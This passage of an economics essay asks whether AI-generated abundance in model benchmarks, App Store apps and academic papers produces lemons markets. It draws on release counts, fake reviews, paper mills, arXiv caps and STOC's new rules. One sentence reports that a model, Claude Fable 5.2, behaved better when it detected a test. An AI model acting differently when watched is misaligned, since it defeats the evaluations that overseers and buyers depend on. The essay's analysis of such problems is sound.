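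Trade in language models shows no sign of the shrinkage that a lemons market would cause. Menlo estimated that business spending on access to the models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, the same months in which Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion* damaged confidence in Chatbot Arena. Spending might have grown even faster if buyers had trusted the scores.

Strong developers have not left either, or stopped publishing scores. OpenAI gave up one benchmark and moved to another. The clearest example of silence came from Meta, when its model was behind. At the launch of Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Meta did not say how it compared with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune found that it trailed them on a public coding leaderboard. Two months later, with a stronger model, Meta published a direct comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. This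 is closer to Grossman's market, in which sellers with good news disclose it, than to one in which the best sellers see no point in doing so.

However, the companies in these examples are all large. They can survive a period of doubt about their scores because customers already know their names and can try their products. A small developer with an excellent model depends much more on a leaderboard to get noticed. The largest companies' launch announcements would not show whether small developers are giving up, and nobody has published a count of those that have.

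Finally, average quality appears to be rising. The Rails tests are useful evidence because the sellers didn't run them. Claude Opus went from 79% in version 4.8 to 92% in version 5, and the Chinese model GLM went from 67% in version 5.2 to 79% in version 5.3. The project ran each task only three times, so small differences mean little, but these gains were 12 and 13 points. Akerlof's model predicts that average quality would fall as the best products left the market.

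## What happened in app stores when software became cheap to make?

AI coding tools helped roughly double the number of new iPhone apps in a year, while downloads hardly grew. The result looks more like congestion than a lemons market, but it has hurt unknown developers with good apps. Most sellers in an app store are small, so damage can be visible there that would not be visible in launches by large AI companies.

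### The surge

Annual releases of new apps on Apple's App Store fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to Sensor Tower estimates published in The Information. They rose 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers released 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026. The full-year record, set in 2016, is about 890,000.

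Appfigures, another analytics firm, put the first-quarter rise at 60%. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* recommends taking such reports "with a large grain of salt", but both firms report a surge.

The likely cause is vibecoding, which is describing a program to an AI tool that then writes it. The Star's article describes Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer who had never made a mobile app. His first, a news reader, took seven weeks and earned about $500 from 1,300 downloads. His second, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and earned about $3,000 from 20,000 downloads.

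Few new apps can do that well, because App Store downloads grew only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026.

### More code, a few more releases, no more users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked software from when it was written to when it reached customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each adopter of an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved changes to their code 180% more often. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

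The economists blame the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. If the incoming work grows by a factor of *A* and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75*A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

In a model fitted to the effects of autocomplete, doubling the incoming work raises output by about 43%, and even unlimited incoming work would raise it by only 59%. The paper calls the model highly stylised. Newer agents also help with the later stages, so those stages may limit output less.

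Demirer and colleagues then counted new apps in several software marketplaces and added up how much people used each month's new apps in the apps' first three months. They couldn't see downloads for iPhone apps, so they counted ratings instead. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come pre-installed.

| Store | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | New apps with almost no users |
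|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat | 79% rising to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025; about 60,000 in 2026 | Roughly flat | A smaller rise (under 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 in 2026 | Falling, as it was before | 18% rising to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

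If total use stays flat while the number of new apps rises by 84%, the average new app gets 46% less use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps haven't helped consumers much, even by offering niche products that suit them better. They reason that if people had switched to such products, those products would have passed the thresholds in the table.

That conclusion may be too strong. The share of new iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, but releases in early 2026 were up by more than the 50% needed to keep the number of such apps constant. So the number of new apps that find a small audience has probably held steady or grown, even though a developer's chance of making one has fallen.

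The study measures quality only through ratings and downloads, so it doesn't show whether the extra apps go unused because they are bad or because people don't come across them. Its data also end in early 2026, and some apps take longer than three months to catch on.

### Bad apps or too many apps?

Most apps are free to download, so a customer can often find out within minutes whether one is any good. This favours congestion as the explanation, because adverse selection depends on buyers being unable to see quality. But some faults stay hidden. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had passed its review as something harmless, such as a calculator or a puzzle, and then changed to commit financial fraud. Customers also can't easily see what an app does with their data,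 or whether its developer will still be fixing it next year.

Trade is the easiest of the four signs of a lemons market to check, and worldwide it has not shrunk. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that people spent $45 billion inside apps in the third quarter of 2026, 4.4% more than a year earlier, while downloads rose 0.1%. Spending per download therefore rose by about 4%. Much of the growth came from generative AI apps, whose revenue doubled, and ChatGPT became the highest-earning app in the world.

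Revenue growth was weaker in the United States and in games. 虎嗅网's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026) reports that US app revenue was only 2% higher in August 2026 than in December 2024, while time spent in apps was 7% higher. Schwarzenbach's *App Store-Umsätze* (2026) reports that worldwide revenue from games fell 4.5% in the second quarter, while revenue from other apps rose 14.6%.

US spending through Apple's store fell by 6% that quarter, the first fall in the ten years that Sensor Tower has tracked it. But Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple reportedly saw US App Store spending fall for the first time* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower largely attributed this to Apple's legal fight with Epic Games, which forced Apple to let developers send customers to outside payment pages. Developers may therefore still have received the money that no longer went through Apple. Apple's finance chief, quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's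 *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026), blamed the following flat quarter on weak mobile gaming and changes to the store's business model. Neither explanation involves customers trusting apps less.

Average quality is harder to judge. *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), by the small app developer Obelisk Club, covers 178,637 apps that appeared in Apple's charts in the autumn. Those that mentioned AI averaged 4.49 stars and the rest 4.4. These ratings are weak evidence that quality has held up, because a bad app that nobody downloads never reaches a chart, and many apps that AI wrote don't mention it. Quality has probably fallen for the average app listed but not for the average app downloaded, which is the pattern congestion would produce.

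There seems to be no good count of established developers who have left, and no measure of whether a high rating now earns a seller less. Neighbouring markets give some reason for concern, and Demirer and colleagues cite two studies of them. Goldberg and Lam (2026) found that AI greatly expanded supply in a stock-image marketplace and crowded out existing sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Sellers do exit when they are crowded out, but this can happen simply because AI images are cheap and good enough, even when buyers see exactly what they are getting.

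### Bought reviews and stars

Customers facing half a million new apps have to rely on ratings to decide what to look at, and sellers were buying ratings long before AI could write reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed products on Amazon whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Recruits bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back, sometimes with a small commission.

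When sellers bought reviews, their products' ratings rose significantly but briefly. The researchers estimated that the reviews themselves increased sales by a large amount, using a brief period when Amazon deleted unusually many of them. When sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for newer products. This suggests that the main users of fake reviews were sellers of poor products, rather than newcomers with good products trying to get noticed. People still kept shopping on Amazon, so a market can keep operating despite a fair amount of fakery in its ratings.

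People also buy GitHub stars, which users award to a project by clicking a button. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (Hao He et al., 2024) describes StarScout, a program that looks for stars that were probably bought. It flags accounts that do almost nothing except award a star, and groups of accounts that star the same projects at around the same time. The number of suspected fakes surged in 2024. Because StarScout relies on suspicious patterns, it can flag real users and miss careful sellers.

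When the software company Dagster investigated the trade in fake GitHub stars in 2023, one shop sold a thousand for $64, or about six cents each, and another charged €0.85 apiece. StarScout's developers found that fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a burden. That makes them a poor investment for a lasting product, but most of the fake stars went to short-lived projects that hid malware in supposed game cheats, pirated software or cryptocurrency bots. The criminals behind those projects may need to look credible for only a few days.

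Faking an app rating can cost less than faking an Amazon review because, with a free app, there is no purchase to refund. AI can also write the review. Customer accounts that look real are scarcer, which may explain why Apple rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create fraudulent ones in 2025. Apple processed 1.3 billion ratings and reviews that year and blocked almost 195 million as fraudulent, or 15%. In 2024 it processed 1.2 billion and removed 143 million, about 12%, according to Apple (2025). Either fraud grew or Apple got better at detecting it, and nobody outside Apple can say how many fakes got through.

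### How Apple responded

Apple checks every app before release, so it could in theory keep bad ones out of its store. In 2025 it reviewed 9.1 million submissions, including updates, and rejected over 2 million. It classed 371,000 submissions, about 4% of the total, as spam, copies of other apps or otherwise misleading. That share was the same in 2024. The increase in submissions had therefore not obviously made the average one more dishonest by the end of 2025, though most of the increase came afterwards.

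Apple has since tightened its rules. Its new guidelines, quoted by 9to5Mac, let it remove certain apps that "are not updated, improved, or do not attract customers". In a crowded store, a lack of customers is weak evidence of low quality, because a good app that nobody has found also has no customers. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in October Apple added rules against developers who deceive its reviewers.

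Apple also blocked updates to the app-building services Replit and Vibecode in March 2026 and removed another, Anything, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. This could at most slow vibecoding on phones, since people can still build apps on a computer. FoxData's *Decoding Apple's Cleanup Cycles*, a blog post by a company that sells app data, counted 6,467 apps removed from the US store on 29 April, compared with 1,200 to 1,500 on a normal day.

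Apple still misses some fake apps. In early December it removed more than a dozen that impersonated Meta's advertising software, but only after an outside investigation exposed them, according to AppleInsider's *Apple pulls fake Meta Ads Manager apps, but ignores the larger pattern* (2026).

Developers complain that app reviews now take much longer, but Apple's figures seem to contradict this. In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), several small and mid-sized game studios describe waiting weeks for a review. One had five apps waiting for more than a week, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Apple replied that it was handling 378,000 submissions a week, more than twice the average for 2025, and that the average review took 1.5 days.

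Both accounts can be true. If 95% of submissions took one day and the other 5% took eleven, the average would be 1.5 days, but nearly 19,000 submissions a week would wait eleven days. Those proportions are hypothetical, but Apple also told Mobilegamer.biz that it prioritizes updates to existing apps and that some new apps take longer because they need extra scrutiny. One studio with a game on sale for about five years had noticed no change.

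Prioritizing updates is sensible because a delayed fix can affect people who already use an app. It also shifts the delays caused by the flood of submissions onto newcomers, whether or not they contributed to it.

### Getting noticed

A developer whom Apple has approved still needs customers, and one traditional way to find them is to write to journalists. In 2026 Adam Engst, who edits the Apple newsletter TidBITS, began to receive personalised pitches from independent developers, at first a few and then several a week. Many were plainly written by AI. Engst came to think that using AI for this is no different in principle from hiring a public-relations firm, and he objects mainly that developers do it badly.

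*Pitching Apps in the AI Era* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Engst and describes a similar flood of pitches. Michael Tsai, a Mac developer and blogger, used to give a decent reply to anyone who had put some effort into a pitch. He now finds this unsustainable and is less likely even to click a link if the message looks like AI. By late October he was getting two to three times as many AI pitches a day as at the start of September.

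Developers' emails come closer to Akerlof's problem than the store itself does. A personal email used to show that a developer cared enough to write one, much as a tailored proposal did on Freelancer.com. Now careless developers can send messages as attentive as those from careful ones. The technology writer Glenn Fleishman, whom Tsai also quotes, notes that some of the developers sending these emails are serious and intend to support their apps for years, but have no obvious way to show it.

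One developer commented under Tsai's post that they would never use AI for writing and had "basically given up on pitching". Another had launched an app without vibecoding it, written to a handful of publications and heard nothing back. Two comments are weak evidence, and neither developer said they were leaving the market. But some honest developers are giving up on pitches because recipients no longer believe them, and this is one way good sellers could start to leave.

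Most new apps earned very little even before the surge. Tsai's *Mobile App Revenue in 2025* quotes data from RevenueCat, which handles app subscriptions. The bottom quarter of new apps made no more than $19 after their first year, while the top 5% made at least $8,880. If AI lets hobbyists make an app in a week of spare time, they can accept those odds. Someone whose more ambitious app would take a year can't, and may decide not to start, in which case the app would never appear in a list of apps that disappeared.

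### The crash of 1983

The American video game market had a similar flood of games four decades earlier, with far worse results. Atari, which made the leading home console, could not stop other companies from selling games for it. Former Atari programmers founded Activision in 1979, and many firms followed, including a division of Quaker Oats, the cereal company. By 1983 shops were clearing unsold games at a fraction of their price. US home video game sales fell from roughly $3 billion in 1983 to about $100 million in 1985.

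Economists who study platforms, including Boudreau and Hagiu in *Platform Rules* (2009), have described this as a lemons market. It fits the theory better than app stores do because customers usually paid $30 or more before playing a game and had little besides the box to judge it by. After a few disappointments, they had reason to pay less for all games, including good ones.

Poor quality was probably only part of the cause. Atari and its rivals also made too many cartridges. Atari rushed out a game based on the film *E.T.* in weeks and produced millions more copies than it could sell. Even excellent games would have ended up in bargain bins if manufacturers had misjudged demand that badly. At the same time, a price war made home computers such as the Commodore 64 affordable, and these could also play games.

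The crash was also largely American. In Britain, anyone could publish games for home computers, and people sold many bad ones on cheap cassettes, but the business kept growing. Low prices and a lively magazine press that reviewed new games may have helped. The British case suggests that a flood of bad games isn't enough on its own to destroy a market.

When Nintendo brought its console to the United States in 1985, the machine contained a chip that rejected cartridges without a matching chip, so other companies needed Nintendo's permission to publish. Nintendo approved each game, manufactured the cartridges and put a seal of quality on the box. It limited most publishers to five games a year and kept those games off rival consoles for two years. The American market recovered, but it is hard to know how much the seal contributed, because Nintendo's own games were very good and plenty of bad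 games carried the seal. The rules also gave Nintendo power over competitors, so it had enough reason to impose them even if they did not improve quality.

Nintendo's limit of five games per publisher may have been its cleverest rule, because it gave publishers a reason to release only their best work, even when Nintendo misjudged a game. Apple could impose a similar limit, but it would do less good today because much of the surge in apps may come from people who release only one or two. Apple added more than 306,000 new developers in 2025, when about 600,000 new apps appeared.

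Unsold apps also do less harm than unsold cartridges. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, told the New York Times that the store is "not like a typical storefront, where you have shelf space". In 1983 a shop stuck with bad games had less room and money for good ones, and the bad games it sold at clearance prices undercut the good ones. An app that nobody opens takes up a place in Apple's review queue, but after that few people see it.

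## What happened in academic publishing when papers became cheap to write?

Researchers who use language models write more papers, and readers can no longer tell which papers are good by their polished prose. Some journals have lost their standing because of fraud, but there is little sign that people have stopped trusting journals in general. The problem is clearest where universities judge researchers by their papers. Theoretical computer scientists have begun to rewrite their conference and hiring rules in response.

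### Two kinds of buyer

In academic publishing, the sellers are authors, who seek credit for their papers instead of money. Credit leads to jobs, promotions and grants. The buyers include other researchers, who want results they can build on, and hiring committees, who treat a list of papers as a signal of the author's ability. Few of these buyers can check most of what they read, so they rely on journals and conferences to verify it. A journal typically asks two or three unpaid experts whether it should publish a paper.

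A paper that relies on AI can be useful to its readers, and so not a lemon to them, but still be a bad signal about its author. Suppose a student asks a language model to prove an open conjecture, and the proof is correct. Anyone who needs the result has gained, but a committee that hires the student for mathematical talent may be making a mistake. *Explaining the New Policies* describes this worry. It comes from the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, who say AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them.

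### More papers, and what the prose reveals

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before a journal has reviewed them. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and used the differences in wording to detect AI help in later abstracts. They counted an author as having adopted AI from their first flagged paper onward.

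Authors who adopted AI posted more papers than similar authors who hadn't: 36.2% more on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science and law). The data end in June 2024, when models were far weaker than today's. AI may not have caused the whole difference. People might start using a language model because they already have a lot to write up, and the method dates each author's adoption by a paper, so every adopter was productive at that moment.

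Some of the extra papers are probably good. Output rose most for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by between 43.0% (on arXiv) and 89.3% (on bioRxiv). For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose 23.7% on arXiv. If a good biologist used to publish little because writing in English was slow, science benefits when that biologist can write faster. Cowgill and colleagues found a similar benefit for experts from non-English-speaking countries who wrote pitches with ChatGPT.

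To test whether prose still indicated quality, Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each paper's abstract from the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

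The detector misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so the AI-assisted group probably contains too many careless people, which may explain part of the reversal. Readers usually can't tell which group a paper belongs to. If journals accepted 50% of plainly written papers, 60% of complex papers written by people and 40% of complex papers written with AI, complex papers would do no better than plain ones once half of them were AI-assisted. Someone who wrote carefully without AI would then get no credit for it, like the Freelancer.com applicants who still wrote their own letters.

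### Invented references and machine-written reviews

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Kusumegi and colleagues examined only citations they could confirm were real and left invented ones to a separate project, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). Some counts of invented references come from companies that sell detection software. One of them, GPTZero, reported in January 2026 that it had found 100 in 51 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another machine-learning conference. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results false, but anyone can catch one by searching for its title, and the reviewers evidently didn't catch these.

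Some reviewers may not have read the papers. Pangram, another detection company, estimated in November 2025 that AI had fully written 21% of roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, and about 1% of the submitted papers. Detectors make mistakes, but only very large errors could explain that difference.

The growth in submissions helps explain why reviewers take shortcuts. STOC's organisers report that submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 for the 2025 conference to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. At the 2026 rate of nearly four reviews a paper, 60,000 papers would need more than 230,000 reviews.

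### Fraud by the batch

Fake research was a growing business before chatbots could write papers. Paper mills mass-produce poor or fabricated studies and sell them, or authorship on them, to people who need publications. In one survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, written papers for others, or had others write theirs.

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong et al., August 2025) collected 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles and compared their growth with that of science as a whole.

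| Type of article | Time for the annual number to double |
|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years |
| Articles that journals later retracted | 3.3 years |
| Articles with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers mostly report problems | 3.6 years |
| All articles | 15 years |

At these rates, paper-mill output would grow about a thousandfold in the time science took to double, so the trend can't continue for long. Part of the apparent growth may come from people looking harder. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud might always have been common and only recently become visible, though they note that experts believe most paper-mill articles remain undetected.

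A paper mill needs journals that will accept its papers, and a few cooperative editors can be enough. At PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor of each article, Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 of 18,329 editors for suspicious patterns. Those 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted articles. More than half of them had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted.

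Most of this fraud has little to do with AI. Richardson and colleagues traced 2,213 articles that shared images, which means the studies can't have happened as described. About 70% of them appeared between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. AI may matter more by helping paper mills avoid detection. Investigators have caught many fakes by their reused images or by "tortured phrases", odd synonyms such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" that paraphrasing software leaves behind but language models don't.

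### The end of Hindawi

Hindawi is an example of a verifier that lost its credibility. It published more than 200 free-to-read journals, funded by fees that authors paid for each accepted paper. The American publisher Wiley bought it in January 2021 for $298 million. Much of Hindawi's growth came from special issues, collections on one topic run by guest editors. Paper mills had infiltrated the editing and reviewing. In the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted or publicly questioned articles, Richardson and colleagues found 53 editors who had accepted later-retracted articles more often than chance could explain.

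Wiley suspended the special issues in October 2022. The following March, Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science index, removed 19 Hindawi journals from it. Many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals, so the author of even an excellent new paper in one of the 19 could get no credit for it.

Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, most of the world's retractions that year, and the total had passed 11,000 by the spring of 2024. Wiley told investors to expect Hindawi to bring in $35–40 million less in one financial year, about an eighth of what it had paid for Hindawi. In December 2023 Wiley announced that it would stop using the Hindawi name. It closed four of the journals in 2023 and another 19 in 2024.

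The Hindawi case is as close as academic publishing has come to the market collapse Akerlof described. Honest authors had good reason to leave, because a Hindawi paper no longer distinguished them from a paper mill's customers. But Wiley lost some of the revenue because it suspended the special issues itself, and the published figures don't show how many honest authors chose to leave.

Wiley put its own name on the Hindawi journals it kept, so it clearly thought that name was still worth something. Readers also have some basis for trusting some fields more than others. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, while the rate peaked at about 4% in two fields of RNA research that paper mills favour. A cancer researcher can therefore distrust papers in those two fields without giving up on the rest of the literature.

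The indexes that expelled Hindawi's journals remove some bad journals, but far too few. Richardson and colleagues followed a business called ARDA, which advertises guaranteed publication in a list of journals. ARDA's 2020 list included 39 journals indexed by Scopus. Scopus later removed a third of them, compared with 0.5% of its active journals overall. When Scopus dropped a group of them, ARDA replaced them on its website with others. Scopus and the Web of Science each remove about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish paper-mill work.

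### Two papers a month

arXiv uses volunteer moderators to keep out work below a minimum standard, though preprint sites don't certify that papers are correct. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The site's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), also reports that the papers submitted that month generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

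The site had already tightened its rules three times in under a year, as Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science reviews and opinion papers that hadn't passed peer review. In January it began requiring an existing author to vouch for each new one. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Since 1 October nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once.

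The chair of arXiv's advisory council, Thomas Dietterich, told Gault that a small share of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay good ones by days or weeks. A cap on submissions per author is a sensible response to this congestion if the problem is that concentrated. Suppose 95 of every hundred submitters send one paper a month and the other five send five each. A limit of two a month would cut the total by 12.5%, from 120 papers to 105. The limit would do nothing if the growth comes from thousands of people who each send one paper.

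With an author cap in place, submissions to the preprint server rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by less than 1%. One month is too little to judge whether the cap works. Teams can also get round it easily, because it applies to whoever submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

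Avasthi (2026) objects to the idea behind the cap and argues that, with AI and automated laboratories, a researcher can now get from a question to a result in days, so the cap ties the pace of published science to volunteers' spare time. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. The cap was announced as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which more or less concedes Avasthi's point.

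### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

The rules in STOC's 2027 call for papers are aimed at authors who can't explain their papers. Each person can be listed as an author on at most five submissions, so co-authors can't get around the limit by taking turns submitting. Authors must give their names, make the paper public, disclose any substantial use of AI, and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the work.

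The talk is the most interesting of these rules because it comes close to meeting Spence's condition. An author who understands the paper can record the talk in an afternoon, on a video call with a few slides. Someone who got the proof from a chatbot has to learn the subject first, or read from a script and risk giving a poor talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require authors to appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

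That power could hurt the people whom language models have helped most. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow welcomes the friction but worries about authors who aren't native English speakers. Reviewers may now mark them down for a hesitant talk, even if language models have fixed their clumsy prose. Fortnow also thinks a fully AI-generated video would be too expensive for most people, "at least for now".

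STOC also stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, a practice it had followed since 2023. The organisers want people to stand behind their work, and they say names make it easier to avoid conflicts of interest. But hurried reviewers can now also see which authors are famous. Kusumegi and colleagues predicted that reviewers would rely on an author's pedigree once prose became uninformative, much as employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation scores.

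There is no sign yet that the new rules have kept submissions to STOC down. Earlier editions drew about 800 papers, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November, STOC's public list showed 1,665. The committee has 99 members, so each would handle about 17 papers on average even if only one member were assigned to each paper. Submissions had risen by 108% at STOC, compared with 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two related conferences with earlier deadlines.

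Without the rules, the number might have been higher. The list also predates the 16 November video deadline, after which the organisers treated any paper without a video as withdrawn. The number of papers withdrawn at that point would be a useful measure of how many authors couldn't or wouldn't explain their work, although a few will simply have missed the deadline.

None of this tests whether a theorem is true. Reviewers may use AI to help check that, and a computer can check some proofs completely. Once correctness is easy to establish, STOC's committee has to decide which true theorems are worth an hour of other people's time.

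### Three papers per candidate

Universities face the same problem when they hire. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. The group also wants committees to test understanding more thoroughly, for example with a blackboard talk. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes and recommends the proposal, and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first.

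The cut-off date implies that the length of a publication list stopped meaning much in the middle of 2026. It also favours established researchers, who can still show everything they wrote before then, while a student who starts now will be judged on three papers and what they can do at a blackboard.

A version of the three-paper rule is already common in Europe. *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, by Huiberts, reports that the German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few attached publications. Every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on asked for three, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did the same. Huiberts argues that under this rule nobody has a reason to care about a fourth paper.

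If luck plays a part, writing more papers still helps a candidate. Suppose each paper has a one-in-twenty chance of looking outstanding. A candidate who writes six can expect 0.3 outstanding papers, while one who uses AI to produce sixty can expect three, enough to fill the application. Reporting the best of many benchmark runs exploits luck in the same way. The blackboard talk is therefore the more important half of the proposal, because a candidate who produces sixty papers will find it harder to understand any of them.

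Committees have few other signals. Fortnow notes that people will word their AI disclosures carefully once employers start to judge them. Recommendation letters were already so inflated that readers had to infer the writer's real opinion from the praise, and many now appear to be AI-written too. One reader commented that they would ignore such a letter completely, assuming its author didn't think the candidate was worth the effort. That would penalize a good student whose professor was merely busy.

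### The four signs, without a price

Submissions have doubled on arXiv and at STOC and tripled at ICLR, so trade has not shrunk as it would in a lemons market. Complex prose is the one signal of quality that has clearly lost value. The evidence that publication itself has lost value is mostly statements of intent. The hiring proposal would give less credit for a long list of recent papers, but nobody has measured whether committees already do this.

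The average quality of submitted papers has probably declined. STOC's organisers expect many more mediocre submissions, and arXiv reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors who slice one study into several articles. Authors who do this are lowering the quality of their papers rather than leaving the market. It is much harder to say whether the papers people read have become worse.

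No one has counted the good researchers who have given up. In the dollar example, good sellers leave when the price falls below $70, but a paper has no price. Its author gets credit instead, often years later, and can't take the paper to a market that offers more. The usual alternative is to leave academic research, which is a bigger step than withdrawing a used car. Researchers with weak papers have even less reason to give up, because most journals charge nothing for a submission and they can keep trying until one accepts.

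A university that counts papers also rewards the author for every one, even the bad ones, whereas a customer who buys one bad product usually won't buy ten more from the same company. Mistakes in papers take years to surface, if they ever do. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 articles with shared images, most of which were already more than three years old.

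## Can buyers test technical claims for themselves?

Buyers can test many technical claims cheaply, which is a strong reason to doubt that gamed benchmarks will produce a lemons market. Akerlof's buyer had to pay for a car before learning how well it ran, but a company choosing a coding assistant can often try several on last month's work and compare the results before committing to one. Security, rare failures and behaviour over long tasks are much harder to check this way.

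### What a trial can reveal

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before purchase, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. A patient may feel well after having an appendix out and still not know whether the operation was necessary.

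*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software among the prime examples of credence goods. A customer can see that a program works without knowing whether a cheaper one would have done the job. In a coding benchmark run by the data company Databricks, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89% of the tasks, at an average cost of $0.05 and $1.62 per task respectively (Le Fil IA, *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines*, 2026). A customer who had only ever used Opus might be satisfied and never learn that a cheaper model had matched its score.

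| Technical claim | When a buyer can judge it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and cost on the buyer's own task | Before buying, in a few runs | Search |
| Success rate on routine tasks | Before buying, in a larger trial | Search, at a price |
| Code that stays easy to maintain | After months of use | Experience |
| Reliability on jobs that take days | After many such jobs | Experience |
| Security, or very rare failures | Perhaps never | Credence |

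Rare failures are hard to test for because most trials contain none. If an agent deletes a customer's files once in a thousand tasks, a trial of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of ending without a deletion. A buyer would need about 3,000 tasks without a deletion to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. Security is harder to test because attackers look for cases that nobody tried. A model that behaves better when it detects a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment, might also do so in a buyer's trial.

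### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose one agent can complete 60% of a buyer's tasks and another can complete 70%. If each attempts ten tasks, luck will put the weaker one ahead about 24% of the time. Researchers usually want two safeguards against luck. If the agents are equally good, the chance of wrongly finding a difference should be 5% (95% confidence). If the ten-point gap is real, the chance of detecting it should be 80% (80% power). The number of tasks each agent must attempt is then roughly

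*n* = 7.85 × *V* / *d*²,

where *d* is the gap, here 0.1, and *V* measures how much luck affects the comparison. When the agents attempt different tasks, *V* is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, and *n* is about 353. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 356.

The number of tasks a buyer needs to tell two agents apart is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their success rates. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 80 tasks per agent, 60% from 65% about 1,470, and 60% from 62% about 9,300. The top three models in the September dispute over Muse Spark 1.3 were within two points of each other, so no ordinary buyer could settle their order, but a buyer who picked the wrong one would lose little. It is much more dangerous when an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has the same benchmark score as one that succeeds 80% of the time, but testing each on about 15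 tasks would usually reveal the difference.

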